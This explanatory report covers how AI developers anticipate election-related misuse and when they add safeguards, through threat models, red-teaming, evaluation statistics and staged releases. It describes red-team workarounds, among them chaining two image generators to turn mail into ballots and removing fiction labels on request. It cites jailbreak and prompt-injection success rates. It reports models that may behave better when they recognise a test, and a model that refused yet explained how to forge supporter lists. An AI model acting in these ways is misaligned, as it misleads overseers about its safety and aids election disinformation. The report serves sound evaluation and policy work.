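# How AI developers anticipate foreseeable misuse and time their safeguards

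## What foreseeable misuse means and how a model is released

Foreseeable misuse of an AI model is harmful use that its developer could reasonably expect before release, based on what the model can do, past incidents or outside warnings. For example, someone could use an image generator, which makes pictures from written requests, to create a fake photograph of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, then post it as proof of election fraud. In June 2026, amid unfounded claims of a rigged primary in California, social media users shared a similar picture of a blue-haired person holding folded papers at a ballot box. Tuquero (2026) traced it to a Google AI tool in *Image of a blue-haired person does not show ‘California voter’ committing fraud*, an article for the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact.

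A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to make misuse harder to carry out or easier to detect, such as a refusal, a filter, or a hidden watermark in a generated image. Some safeguards are ready at launch, while others are added months later. Developers, researchers and regulators disagree about how much of that delay is avoidable.

### Misuse, malfunction and ordinary use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". That definition excludes accidents, incompetence and malfunction, where a system fails at the job its maker built it for. Chatbots often malfunction on election questions, giving wrong answers when nobody is trying to deceive a voter. Before a May 2026 vote in Scotland, researchers found that chatbots got 34% of election questions wrong, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's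 AI-Fueled Information Challenge*. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, found a factual error in one out of three chatbot responses. Hendrix (2026) discusses that figure with Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

Harm can also come from ordinary use, with no bad actor and no obvious fault. Political campaigns now use chatbots to talk with voters, and Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that voters may come away with promises the campaign does not actually endorse. The campaign is using the product much as the seller meant it to. (If the chatbot invents the promise outright, the case slides back towards malfunction. The borders are not sharp.)

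The distinction matters because fixing a malfunction can make misuse worse. The ballot box in the June picture had warped and misspelt lettering, one of the signs Tuquero pointed to. Engineers see garbled text as a defect, and developers have been fixing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists dense text among the model's improvements. Norden told Hendrix that text might have given a fake away a couple of years ago but is now "super convincing".

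Intent is also hard to infer from a request. A film-maker and a forger might type the same sentence about a stuffed ballot box. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that "misuse" is a contentious and political concept, and they worry about restrictions that reduce legitimate use more than harmful use. They give the example of DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, rejecting a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

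### What "reasonably" adds

The European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose", when that use "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

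This definition does not require intent, so it is broader than Anderljung and Hazell's and can cover someone who carelessly ignores the instructions. Banning a misuse also does not remove it from the definition. A developer's usage policy, its written rules on what users may not do, can ban fake ballot photographs, but the ban helps to put such pictures outside the intended purpose, which is where the definition starts to apply.

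Without the word "reasonably", the definition would cover anything a person might conceivably do, and no developer could prepare for that. The natural reading of the word limits the definition to what a competent developer would expect people to do, given the information available, which excludes far-fetched schemes. Published warnings and past incidents count as available information even if no one at the company read them. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the phrase to proportionality and to the state of the art, which suggests that the law will expect more of providers as techniques improve.

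### How much a developer can know in advance

Whether Google could have foreseen the June picture depends on how detailed a prediction must be to count as foresight. A developer may know only what kind of misuse to expect, or also its likely form, or even its scale and date.

By September 2022, it was public knowledge that image generators could be used for political propaganda and disinformation. One month after Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo called for an investigation. Anderljung and Hazell report that her letter listed both uses among the possible harms.

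The likely form of misuse was publicly known by March 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, ran 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election through four image generators, and 41% of the 160 runs produced election disinformation. One of the successful prompts asked for boxes of ballots in a dumpster. A person stuffing a drop box belongs to the same small set of stories, which hardly changes between elections. Norden said he would bet that the 2026 conspiracy theories would repeat the tropes of the previous four national elections, including the election worker who stuffs the ballot box.

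Election days are scheduled, so this misuse is easier to date than most, but people could only guess how many fakes would circulate and how many people would believe them. That gap is serious because the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A developer who knows only the kind and form of misuse can describe the harm but has no firm number for either quantity. Anderljung and Hazell add that the uses of large models are themselves hard to foresee, so even a careful assessment before launch will miss some.

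Safeguards differ in how much foresight they require. A developer must know what form misuse will take before it can build a filter against fake ballot photographs, and when misuse is likely before it can schedule extra monitoring staff for election week. Holding back a whole product would require some idea of the scale of misuse, which is the hardest to estimate before anyone has used the product.

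### From training to launch

A model goes through training, testing, assembly into a product, launch and then months of use. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update written with advisers from 30 countries, sorts technical safeguards into those used in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

A developer can leave some data out of training. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images from the training set of DALL-E 2, and a model trained on few such images is worse at making them. Bengio and colleagues report that data filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Filtering is poorly suited to preventing fake images of ballot fraud, because they need only a person, a box and some paper, and no developer would remove all images of such common things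 from its data.

The next step is refusal training, in which human evaluators rate the model's answers and further training makes the kinds they rate well more likely. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. Before launch, they usually do some red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results from the model, and they report their tests and safeguards in a document called a system card.

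In the finished product, filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how this works for one image generator. The system first refuses some requests outright. For the rest, a separate safety model checks the text and any uploaded images, and blocks generation if it finds a violation. Otherwise, the generator creates the image, and the safety model checks it before the user sees it. This last check is useful against election fakes because an innocent-sounding request can still produce an incriminating scene.

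The developer can also limit access to the model through measures such as identity checks, caps on how much one account can generate, and staged release, which opens the model to more users step by step. All of these depend on the developer keeping the model on servers it controls and letting users reach it only through an app or a programming interface.

Provenance data is information attached to or hidden in a file that shows the file was made with AI. The June picture carried two such marks, a visible logo of Google's Gemini and an invisible watermark called SynthID. PolitiFact published its finding three days after the posts appeared. Neither mark had stopped anyone from making or sharing the picture. Bengio and colleagues note that fairly simple processing can remove or forge such signals.

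Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so it can catch misuse that no single request would reveal. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. OpenAI shut the effort down, but legitimate outlets had already published some of the work.

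None of these layers stops all misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite results in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past a model's safeguards about half the time. Developers therefore combine several layers, hoping that one will block what another misses.

### What a developer can still change after launch

| Safeguard | Can the developer add it after launch? | What happens on a downloaded copy |
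|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Only by training a new model | It stays in the model and is relatively hard to undo |
| Refusal training | Yes, by training further and replacing the hosted model | Users can train it away |
| Filters on requests and outputs | Yes | Users can delete them |
| Access limits | Yes, for future use | They no longer apply |
| Provenance data | Yes, for new files only | Users can often switch it off or strip it out |
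| Account monitoring | Yes | The developer has no accounts to watch |

Most safeguards on a hosted model can therefore change on any day after launch, and they can get weaker as well as stronger. When Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center repeated their spring tests in October 2026, Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

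Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model produces, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. Any filters are then ordinary software that the user can edit. Anderljung and Hazell report that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by removing a few lines of code. Safeguards inside the weights are somewhat harder to remove. Researchers have used "unlearning" to try to make models resist harmful modification, but Bengio and colleagues cite work that reversed it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. They find that filtering the training data is more robust, but this helps little in the ballot case for the reason already given.

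A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model later, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Any protection the developer wants those copies to have must be in the weights on release day.

### Four dates and the safeguard delay

Four dates make it possible to compare one case with another:

- when the risk became known
- when the product launched
- when someone first reported misuse
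- when a working safeguard arrived

Safeguard delay is the time between a product's launch and the arrival of a working safeguard against a misuse that was already foreseeable at launch. If K is the date the risk became known, L the launch date and S the date a working safeguard arrived, the delay is S − L, provided K comes before L. A safeguard that is ready at launch gives a delay of zero. Reacting slowly to a risk that became known only after launch is a separate failing, which this measure does not cover. The calculation does not use the date of the first reported misuse, which indicates only roughly whether anyone exploited the gap, because misuse can go unnoticed for a long time.

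The case of ChatGPT and fake ballot photographs shows how safeguard delay is calculated and how much the result depends on which version is counted. The risk was known by March 2024 at the latest. OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026. In the Brennan Center's first tests, which ran from February to August, ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic election fakes. In October, Ahmed writes, it consistently answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. The delay for version 2.0 was therefore less than six months. But OpenAI dated its card for version 2.5 September 8, and if the cartoons came in with that version, it had no delay. Measured from the ChatGPT Plus generator that the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested in March 2024, the delay is more than two and a half years, unless a safeguard worked for a time in between. OpenAI keeps releasing new versions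 (its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for 2.6), so a figure for safeguard delay means little without the name of the product whose launch it is measured from. A researcher's test does not count as reported misuse, and the June picture came from Google's tool, so neither provides a date of reported misuse for ChatGPT.

"Working" also needs a strict reading, under which a safeguard doesn't count if one more request can undo it, whatever the developer has announced. In the first round of tests, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and refused to remove the label. The faster version removed it on request. The video and image company Runway had a partial safeguard. When asked for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, its tool drew ordinary mail instead of ballots. Ahmed's team then uploaded that image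 to Gemini and asked it to change the mail to ballots, which it did. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, retested six image generators that October and found real safety improvements at only one company. On that evidence, the others still lacked working safeguards less than two weeks before the midterms.

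## How developers look for misuse before launch

Before launch, a developer has to identify likely misuses and then find out whether its model will assist with them. Threat modelling and past incidents help with the first task, while red-teaming, automated tests and small trials show how the model behaves.

### Threat modelling

A threat model describes who would misuse a product, how they would do it and what they would gain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develops its threat models with outside experts, particularly in areas it considers high-risk.

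In the ballot-box case, one plausible misuser is a partisan with a phone who wants a single convincing picture that evening and might send five requests. Another is a paid team running an influence operation, an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The team wants hundreds of posts over several weeks, from accounts that seem to belong to different people, and doesn't depend much on any single picture. Account monitoring could catch the team but would almost certainly miss the partisan, because five requests are too few to form much of a pattern. Only a refusal or an image filter would stop him. A developer that had considered only the team could therefore launch with excellent monitoring but no safeguard that would stop the partisan.

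This work takes few resources and can start before the model exists. But it depends on the imagination of the people doing it, and it cannot show whether the finished model will comply.

### Tools for listing harms

Researchers have built software to help developers imagine a system's possible uses and harms. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes several of these tools. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a planned system might harm particular groups of people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU AI Act. For people prototyping an AI application, Farsight finds incident reports that resemble the prompt they are writing and suggests uses, affected people and harms that they can explore and edit.

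RiskLens itself, released in November 2026, searches 2,034 past AI incidents for the ones most relevant to a new product. A language model first describes the product and every incident under eight headings, such as the technology, the target users and the type of output. The tool then computes a relevance score:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match under heading i, and 0 otherwise. The term s measures how similar the text of the two descriptions is. Training sets the weights β and the constant b, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. An image generator would probably match an old case of faked campaign photographs under several headings, so that case should rank high. The user sees the top five incidents, each with a scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product.

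Tang and colleagues had 21 people familiar with AI assess a product with the tool. Judging by their diagrams and spoken accounts, participants considered a broader range of risks, used incidents more often to justify their judgments and worked in a more structured way. They also pointed out things the tool had missed, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the researchers added 13 headings in response. In a separate comparison, a language model acting as judge preferred RiskLens's choice of incidents to a generic baseline's 86.2% of the time, rising to 91.4% with the new headings. The second figure makes the tool look somewhat better than it should, because the judge was applying criteria drawn from the same user study. Neither the study nor the comparison tested whether people who use the tool foresee harms that later occur.

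### Learning from past incidents

Developers also keep records of misuse on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations. Anthropic used what it learned from these cases to strengthen its safeguards.

Developers can use real cases of misuse to correct a threat model. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 enforcement actions over election-related use worldwide that year. The violations the company saw around the US election were mainly political campaigning, which its rules banned at the time. Staff who had expected mostly forged evidence would have had reason to revise their threat model.

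A developer can record only the misuse it detects. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that Google's recent bulletin on influence operations mentions no campaign that used Google's own generative products. Perhaps nobody ran such a campaign, or perhaps Google missed one or left it out of the bulletin.

Records also lag behind the models. The cases in Anthropic's 2026 review involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, an attempt at illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), involved the stronger Fable and Mythos class. A new model may enable a kind of misuse that nobody could have attempted with earlier models.

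### Expert red-teaming and policy testing

Once a developer has a list of likely misuses, people can try them on the model. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how the company did this for that year's elections through a form of red-teaming it calls Policy Vulnerability Testing. Staff and outside experts, including Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, first chose topics such as voter targeting and disinformation. The experts then wrote prompts, starting with questions an ordinary voter might ask and moving to steadily more hostile ones, and tried each several times. They compared the answers with Anthropic's usage policy and met with the company's staff to decide what to fix first.

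Anthropic ran more than a dozen rounds of this testing in 2024. It tested before votes in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union, and during the US election it checked daily how Claude responded to misinformation narratives. Anthropic was still unprepared when France called a snap election that summer. Claude's training data ended too early to include the new date, so Claude could not answer voters accurately.

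Reading a model's answers closely can catch failures that counting refusals would miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated user who kept asking for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing but explained in prose how someone could construct such a list.

Experts can also find gaps in the policy itself. After its 2024 tests, Anthropic added clearer language against generating misinformation and advocating for candidates. Scores from policy testing are hard to compare over time because developers can change the rules being tested. In *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), Anthropic barred people from using Claude to promote a candidate, but by April 2026 it counted "creating campaign content" among legitimate requests, so a model that refused to write a candidate's leaflet would have passed in 2024 but failed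 in 2026.

### Automated evaluations

Expert testing is slow and expensive, so Anthropic gives a language model a handful of the experts' questions and has it write hundreds more in the same format. Software can then run the whole set on several models in minutes. Staff checked 64 of the more than 700 generated questions about EU elections and judged 89% relevant. At that rate, the full set would contain roughly 80 irrelevant questions. The generated questions also stay close to the originals, so if no expert asked about ballot stuffing, the larger set may well omit it too.

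The results in that 2024 account concern malfunction, such as whether Claude told voters how old its information was. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives figures for misuse. Its test set contains 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%).

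Both did worse in simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, responding appropriately 94% and 90% of the time. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduced a new set of such conversations, with twelve scenarios that include psychological targeting of voters, code to help clone an official's voice, and packaging invented election claims as viral content. A simulated user escalates a little with each message. Each scenario runs ten times with different users and lengths, for a total of 120 conversations.

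The results below come from Anthropic's September card. Anthropic ran the tests without its usual system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

| Claude model | Harmful requests handled safely | Legitimate requests refused | Long conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% | 0% | 90% (± 5) |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% (± 4) |
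| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% (± 4) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 88% (± 6) |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 0% | 93% (± 5) |

Single-request tests have become too easy to distinguish one model from another. Models still fail in about one in ten longer conversations, and a determined forger is unlikely to stop after the first refusal.

### Agents that run a whole campaign

An AI agent could also run an influence operation, opening accounts and posting without a person directing each step. Anthropic first tested for this before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026. Its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

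Anthropic rebuilt the test for its July card. The model now works in a simulation of several social networks, where it must find phone numbers and email addresses to open accounts, then post, read replies and track results over a campaign lasting several weeks. The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how fast they can post. The operator sometimes changes the goal halfway through. One scenario calls for fake grassroots accounts that discourage people from turning out for a particular candidate, and the other for messages that inflame divisions between demographic groups. The model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three sizes, and Anthropic reports the median score, out of 32, for the largest.

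A version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training scored 23.5 on voter suppression and 26.0 on polarisation. In the September card, the equivalent version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5. Those scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk. That tier describes a model that can run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build trust with people and change their beliefs over the long term. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum the test could measure and Claude simulated the targets.

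Both reasons are sound, but they leave the question open. Anthropic had made a test harder for a card dated July 24, but it was too easy for a model whose card appeared on September 1, and the company was still developing a replacement two months before the midterms. The fully trained models refused both scenarios, which is reassuring, but it means safety depends heavily on the models continuing to refuse.

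### Trials with a small group

A staged release can begin with a small trial. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes such a release, in which the public received Fable 5 while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

A trial with real users can reveal behavior that no threat model lists. It is much less likely to reveal election fraud, since people who pass a developer's vetting are presumably less inclined to forge evidence than the general public. Even if users were chosen at random and one in 10,000 would fake a ballot photograph, a trial of 1,000 users would have about a 90% chance of including none of them. A trial held in spring would also reveal little of what people attempt in October. Anthropic found that election topics made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use in 2024, rising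 to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

In June, Bernard compared the three companies' public plans for the 2026 midterms. Anthropic described its misuse tests in some detail. OpenAI described the watermarks and metadata it adds to generated media, a tool for checking whether an image carries them, and a ban on mass campaign messaging. OpenAI also has a team that investigates influence operations and regularly publishes its findings.

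Google likewise described its watermarking and its policies for search, advertising and YouTube. Politicians can now use YouTube's tool for detecting their likeness in videos. But Google did not discuss specific guardrails to stop people making deceptive content with Gemini, its image generator Nano Banana or its video generator Veo.

Much of this helps people identify a fake after someone has made it. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 explains how its filters try to block harmful pictures earlier, but Bernard's comparison contains no figure from either company for how often its image tools refuse to make an election fake. Anthropic has the most detailed election tests of the three companies, but its figures can't fill this gap because Claude does not generate images, audio or video, and so could not make the ballot photograph. Much of the evidence about products that could make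 it has to come from outside testers such as the Brennan Center.

### What a test with no failures can show

A model that scores 100% on a test of 300 harmful requests may still fail on other requests like them. If it fails on a fraction p of all such requests, the chance that 300 independent requests all pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A perfect score therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1%, at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In a million similar attempts, a 1% failure rate would produce about 10,000 failures.

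By statisticians' rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. To bring that limit down to one failure in 10,000, a developer would need to test about 30,000 different prompts with no failures.

Anthropic reports Mythos 5.1's score as 99.67%, plus or minus 0.66 points, but gives no margin for other models' 100% scores. The standard formula for a margin of error returns zero when a test records no failures, which makes a perfect score look certain. An exact calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.6% for Mythos 5.1, which failed once, and 1% for a model with no failures. This difference is weak evidence that one model is safer than the other. Fable 5 scored 99.33% in the July card, equivalent to two failures in 300, and 100% in the September card.

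Conclusions from the long conversations are even less precise. The 120 conversations are ten runs each of twelve scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are likely to go wrong in similar ways, so they provide less information than 120 separate scenarios would.

### Attackers who adapt

The 1% limit holds only if real attempts resemble the test prompts. Anthropic drew its prompts from patterns in real use, so the limit may hold for casual misuse. If 1% of possible wordings get past a safeguard, a test that samples wordings at random will find a failure rate of about 1%. But a determined attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it and succeed nearly every time. If the attacker posts it online, thousands of others can do the same.

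An attacker may not need many tries to get past a safeguard. If each try is independent and has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. Bengio and colleagues' figure of about 50% success within ten tries implies a success rate of nearly 7% per try, again assuming the tries are independent.

That figure concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Anthropic has measured how much it matters whether the attacker adapts. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Fable 5.1 against a fixed collection of known attacks, and in coding tasks an attacker had a 0.3% chance of succeeding within 15 tries. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker that improves its methods with practice. On a different set of coding tasks, 57% of that attacker's attempts succeeded, and it succeeded at least once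 in 38 of 40 scenarios. Extra safeguards cut its success rate to 13% of attempts, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

These figures do not transfer directly to elections. The automated attacker had trained on the scenarios it faced, an advantage that real attackers usually lack. All its successes before the extra safeguards came from an older model to which Anthropic's system passes some requests. Still, the gap is so wide that a perfect score on fixed election prompts is little evidence that a system would withstand a patient adversary. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

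The model may also recognise that it is being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, every score above is too high. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. Those audits looked for bad behaviour by the model generally, not election misuse.

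Other safeguards reduce this risk. If an attacker needs dozens of tries, each one is another chance for account monitoring to detect them, and Anthropic runs additional monitoring once a model is in use. Anthropic also relies on the system prompt to reduce election abuse, though the September results show no clear benefit from it. Fable 5.1 handled 88% of the long election conversations appropriately with the prompt, compared with 90% for the same underlying model without it.

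## The case for releasing in stages and learning from use

Even carefully designed tests before launch miss some misuse. One response is to release a model early, to a limited number of people or in a weaker form, and improve the safeguards as misuse appears. OpenAI, the best-known defender of this policy, calls it iterative deployment. The policy goes further than releasing a single model in stages, because developers also use what they learn from each model to improve the safeguards on the next one.

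OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since no amount of testing can predict "all the ways people will abuse" a product. If that is right, a developer that waits until it has thought of everything will never launch, or will launch with safeguards against the wrong things. A small early release lets the developer watch what people try, and a few hundred users can do only limited damage.

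Releasing in stages also gives everyone else, including lawmakers, time to adjust. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning systems generally smarter than humans) argued that releasing weaker systems first reduces "one shot to get it right" scenarios and lets people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". People who have already seen a clumsy fake may also be harder to fool with a good one.

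These arguments do not excuse leaving a known risk unaddressed. In its 2023 post, OpenAI also promised to work hard on foreseeable risks before deployment and to release systems with substantial safeguards in place. Learning from use is for the risks that remain. Fake ballot photographs are an awkward case for this view because many people foresaw them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for a page or more. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake social media posts, and mass-produced spam and phishing. OpenAI also warned that such technology was making disinformation campaigns cheaper. It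 withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the training code, and released only a version with 117 million parameters.

OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. The company adopted the term "staged release" only in May, as MIT Technology Review reported that August. By then it was publishing a version with 345 million parameters and sharing two larger ones with partners in AI and security. The public received the 762-million version in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. (Later accounts count the parameters slightly differently, giving 124 million for the smallest version.)

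Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model and how much work a human still had to do. It also looked for signs of real misuse and estimated how soon others would build something similar. It published large sets of samples from all four models to help researchers develop ways to detect machine-written text.

According to the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported in August that its partners' research had confirmed that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very difficult to detect. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

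The lack of known misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone could run a downloaded copy without OpenAI knowing. In May, the company had said it was relying partly on experts' inferences about uses it could not observe. The finding also covered only the smaller versions. The replications probably mattered more to the decision, because withholding the full model offered less protection once five other groups had built it.

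### Whether the caution was excessive

Many academic researchers thought so at the time. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, critics called the warnings overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had made that suspicion more plausible by demonstrating the withheld model to selected news outlets. The decision also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

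OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics' view. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution". The company linked that caution to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, leaving developers little to do beforehand except practise on weak systems.

Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. He said the company had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, as iterative deployment recommends, and that expecting a leap played no part in the decision. The 2019 announcement supports him, since the dangers it describes are disinformation, spam and impersonation. Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was coming to treat concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger,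 and to "just keep shipping" otherwise.

A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives, so the uneventful outcome does not settle the dispute. The delay kept the full model from researchers for nine months, and nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to. The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when abilities grow exponentially, a company that waits for visible effects before acting will act too late.

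### GPT-3 and control after release

From June 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved developers send requests through a programming interface. OpenAI explained that this felt "inherently safer" than an open-source release because it could adjust access if harmful uses emerged. With GPT-2, the company could only decide when to publish the next version, but the interface also let it cut off users.

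OpenAI began with a private beta. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how staff reviewed customers' planned uses, capped how much text they could generate and tried out riskier applications, such as long-form writing, with a few of them. OpenAI ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. It had learned that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, which is strong evidence for releasing in stages. The company also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy.

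### DALL-E 2 and the limits on faces

OpenAI's rollout of the image generator DALL-E 2 came closest to a textbook staged release. In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws. One of their main suggestions was to restrict the first release to trusted users, according to a news feature reproduced in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI agreed, then widened access over the next few months while changing its rules on realistic faces.

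| 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Rule on faces |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic faces |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | The same request |
| June | Preview users | OpenAI relaxed the limit on sharing |
| July | A million more people, invited over several weeks | The system rejected uploads of realistic faces and requests for public figures |
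| September | Anyone who signed up | Users could upload and edit people's faces |

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reports that OpenAI lifted the upload ban after building new tools to detect misuse. OpenAI thus replaced a crude safeguard with a more precise one. The ban had blocked harmless images, such as the picture of Joe Biden in a funny hat, but this inconvenienced legitimate users rather than harming the people someone might have faked.

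OpenAI's rules in July 2022 also banned political content. Michigan Public (2022) reported that this included images of ballot boxes. The company had therefore thought of this misuse at least 20 months before the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested OpenAI's image generator in March 2024.

The preview also produced data on misuse. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had made more than 3 million images by mid-May. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than 0.015% of downloaded or shared images, which would be at most about 450 images if users had downloaded or shared every one they made.

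According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day by late September. At the same rate, that could mean up to 300 violations a day, counting only those OpenAI's systems caught. The company said lessons from real use had made the wider release possible. But competition had also grown. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* notes that Midjourney had opened its image generator to the public in July and Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August.

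### ChatGPT as a research preview

Two months later, on November 30, 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview", this time without limiting access to a small group of trusted users. OpenAI (2022) presented the launch as the latest step in its iterative deployment and said that lessons from earlier models had shaped the safeguards. It warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions and that its filter would miss some unsafe content. Users could report problems through the product, and OpenAI also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

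Neuron Makers' *The Research Preview*, a chapter of an online book, describes ChatGPT's launch as a low-stakes demo that within two months became the fastest-growing consumer product in history. OpenAI later called the launch a "Rorschach test". People who expected AI to progress gradually saw it as a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden leap thought it set back safety.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

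Learning from use is worth the risk if early harm is small, visible and reversible. The developer must also be able to change the product, and the first users must resemble the later public.

Harm is often hard for the developer to see. OpenAI can monitor requests on a hosted service, but the harm from a fake ballot photograph happens after the user downloads it and posts it on social media. If the request seemed innocent, the company may never count the picture as misuse.

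A developer can reverse a release only if it keeps control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI began with a hosted version of Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. No later safeguard could reach those copies. Even a developer with full control can't undo harm that has already happened. It can close a spammer's account and stop most of the spam that would have followed, but if people see a forged picture the night before they vote, a filter added the next week can't undo any effect it had on their votes.

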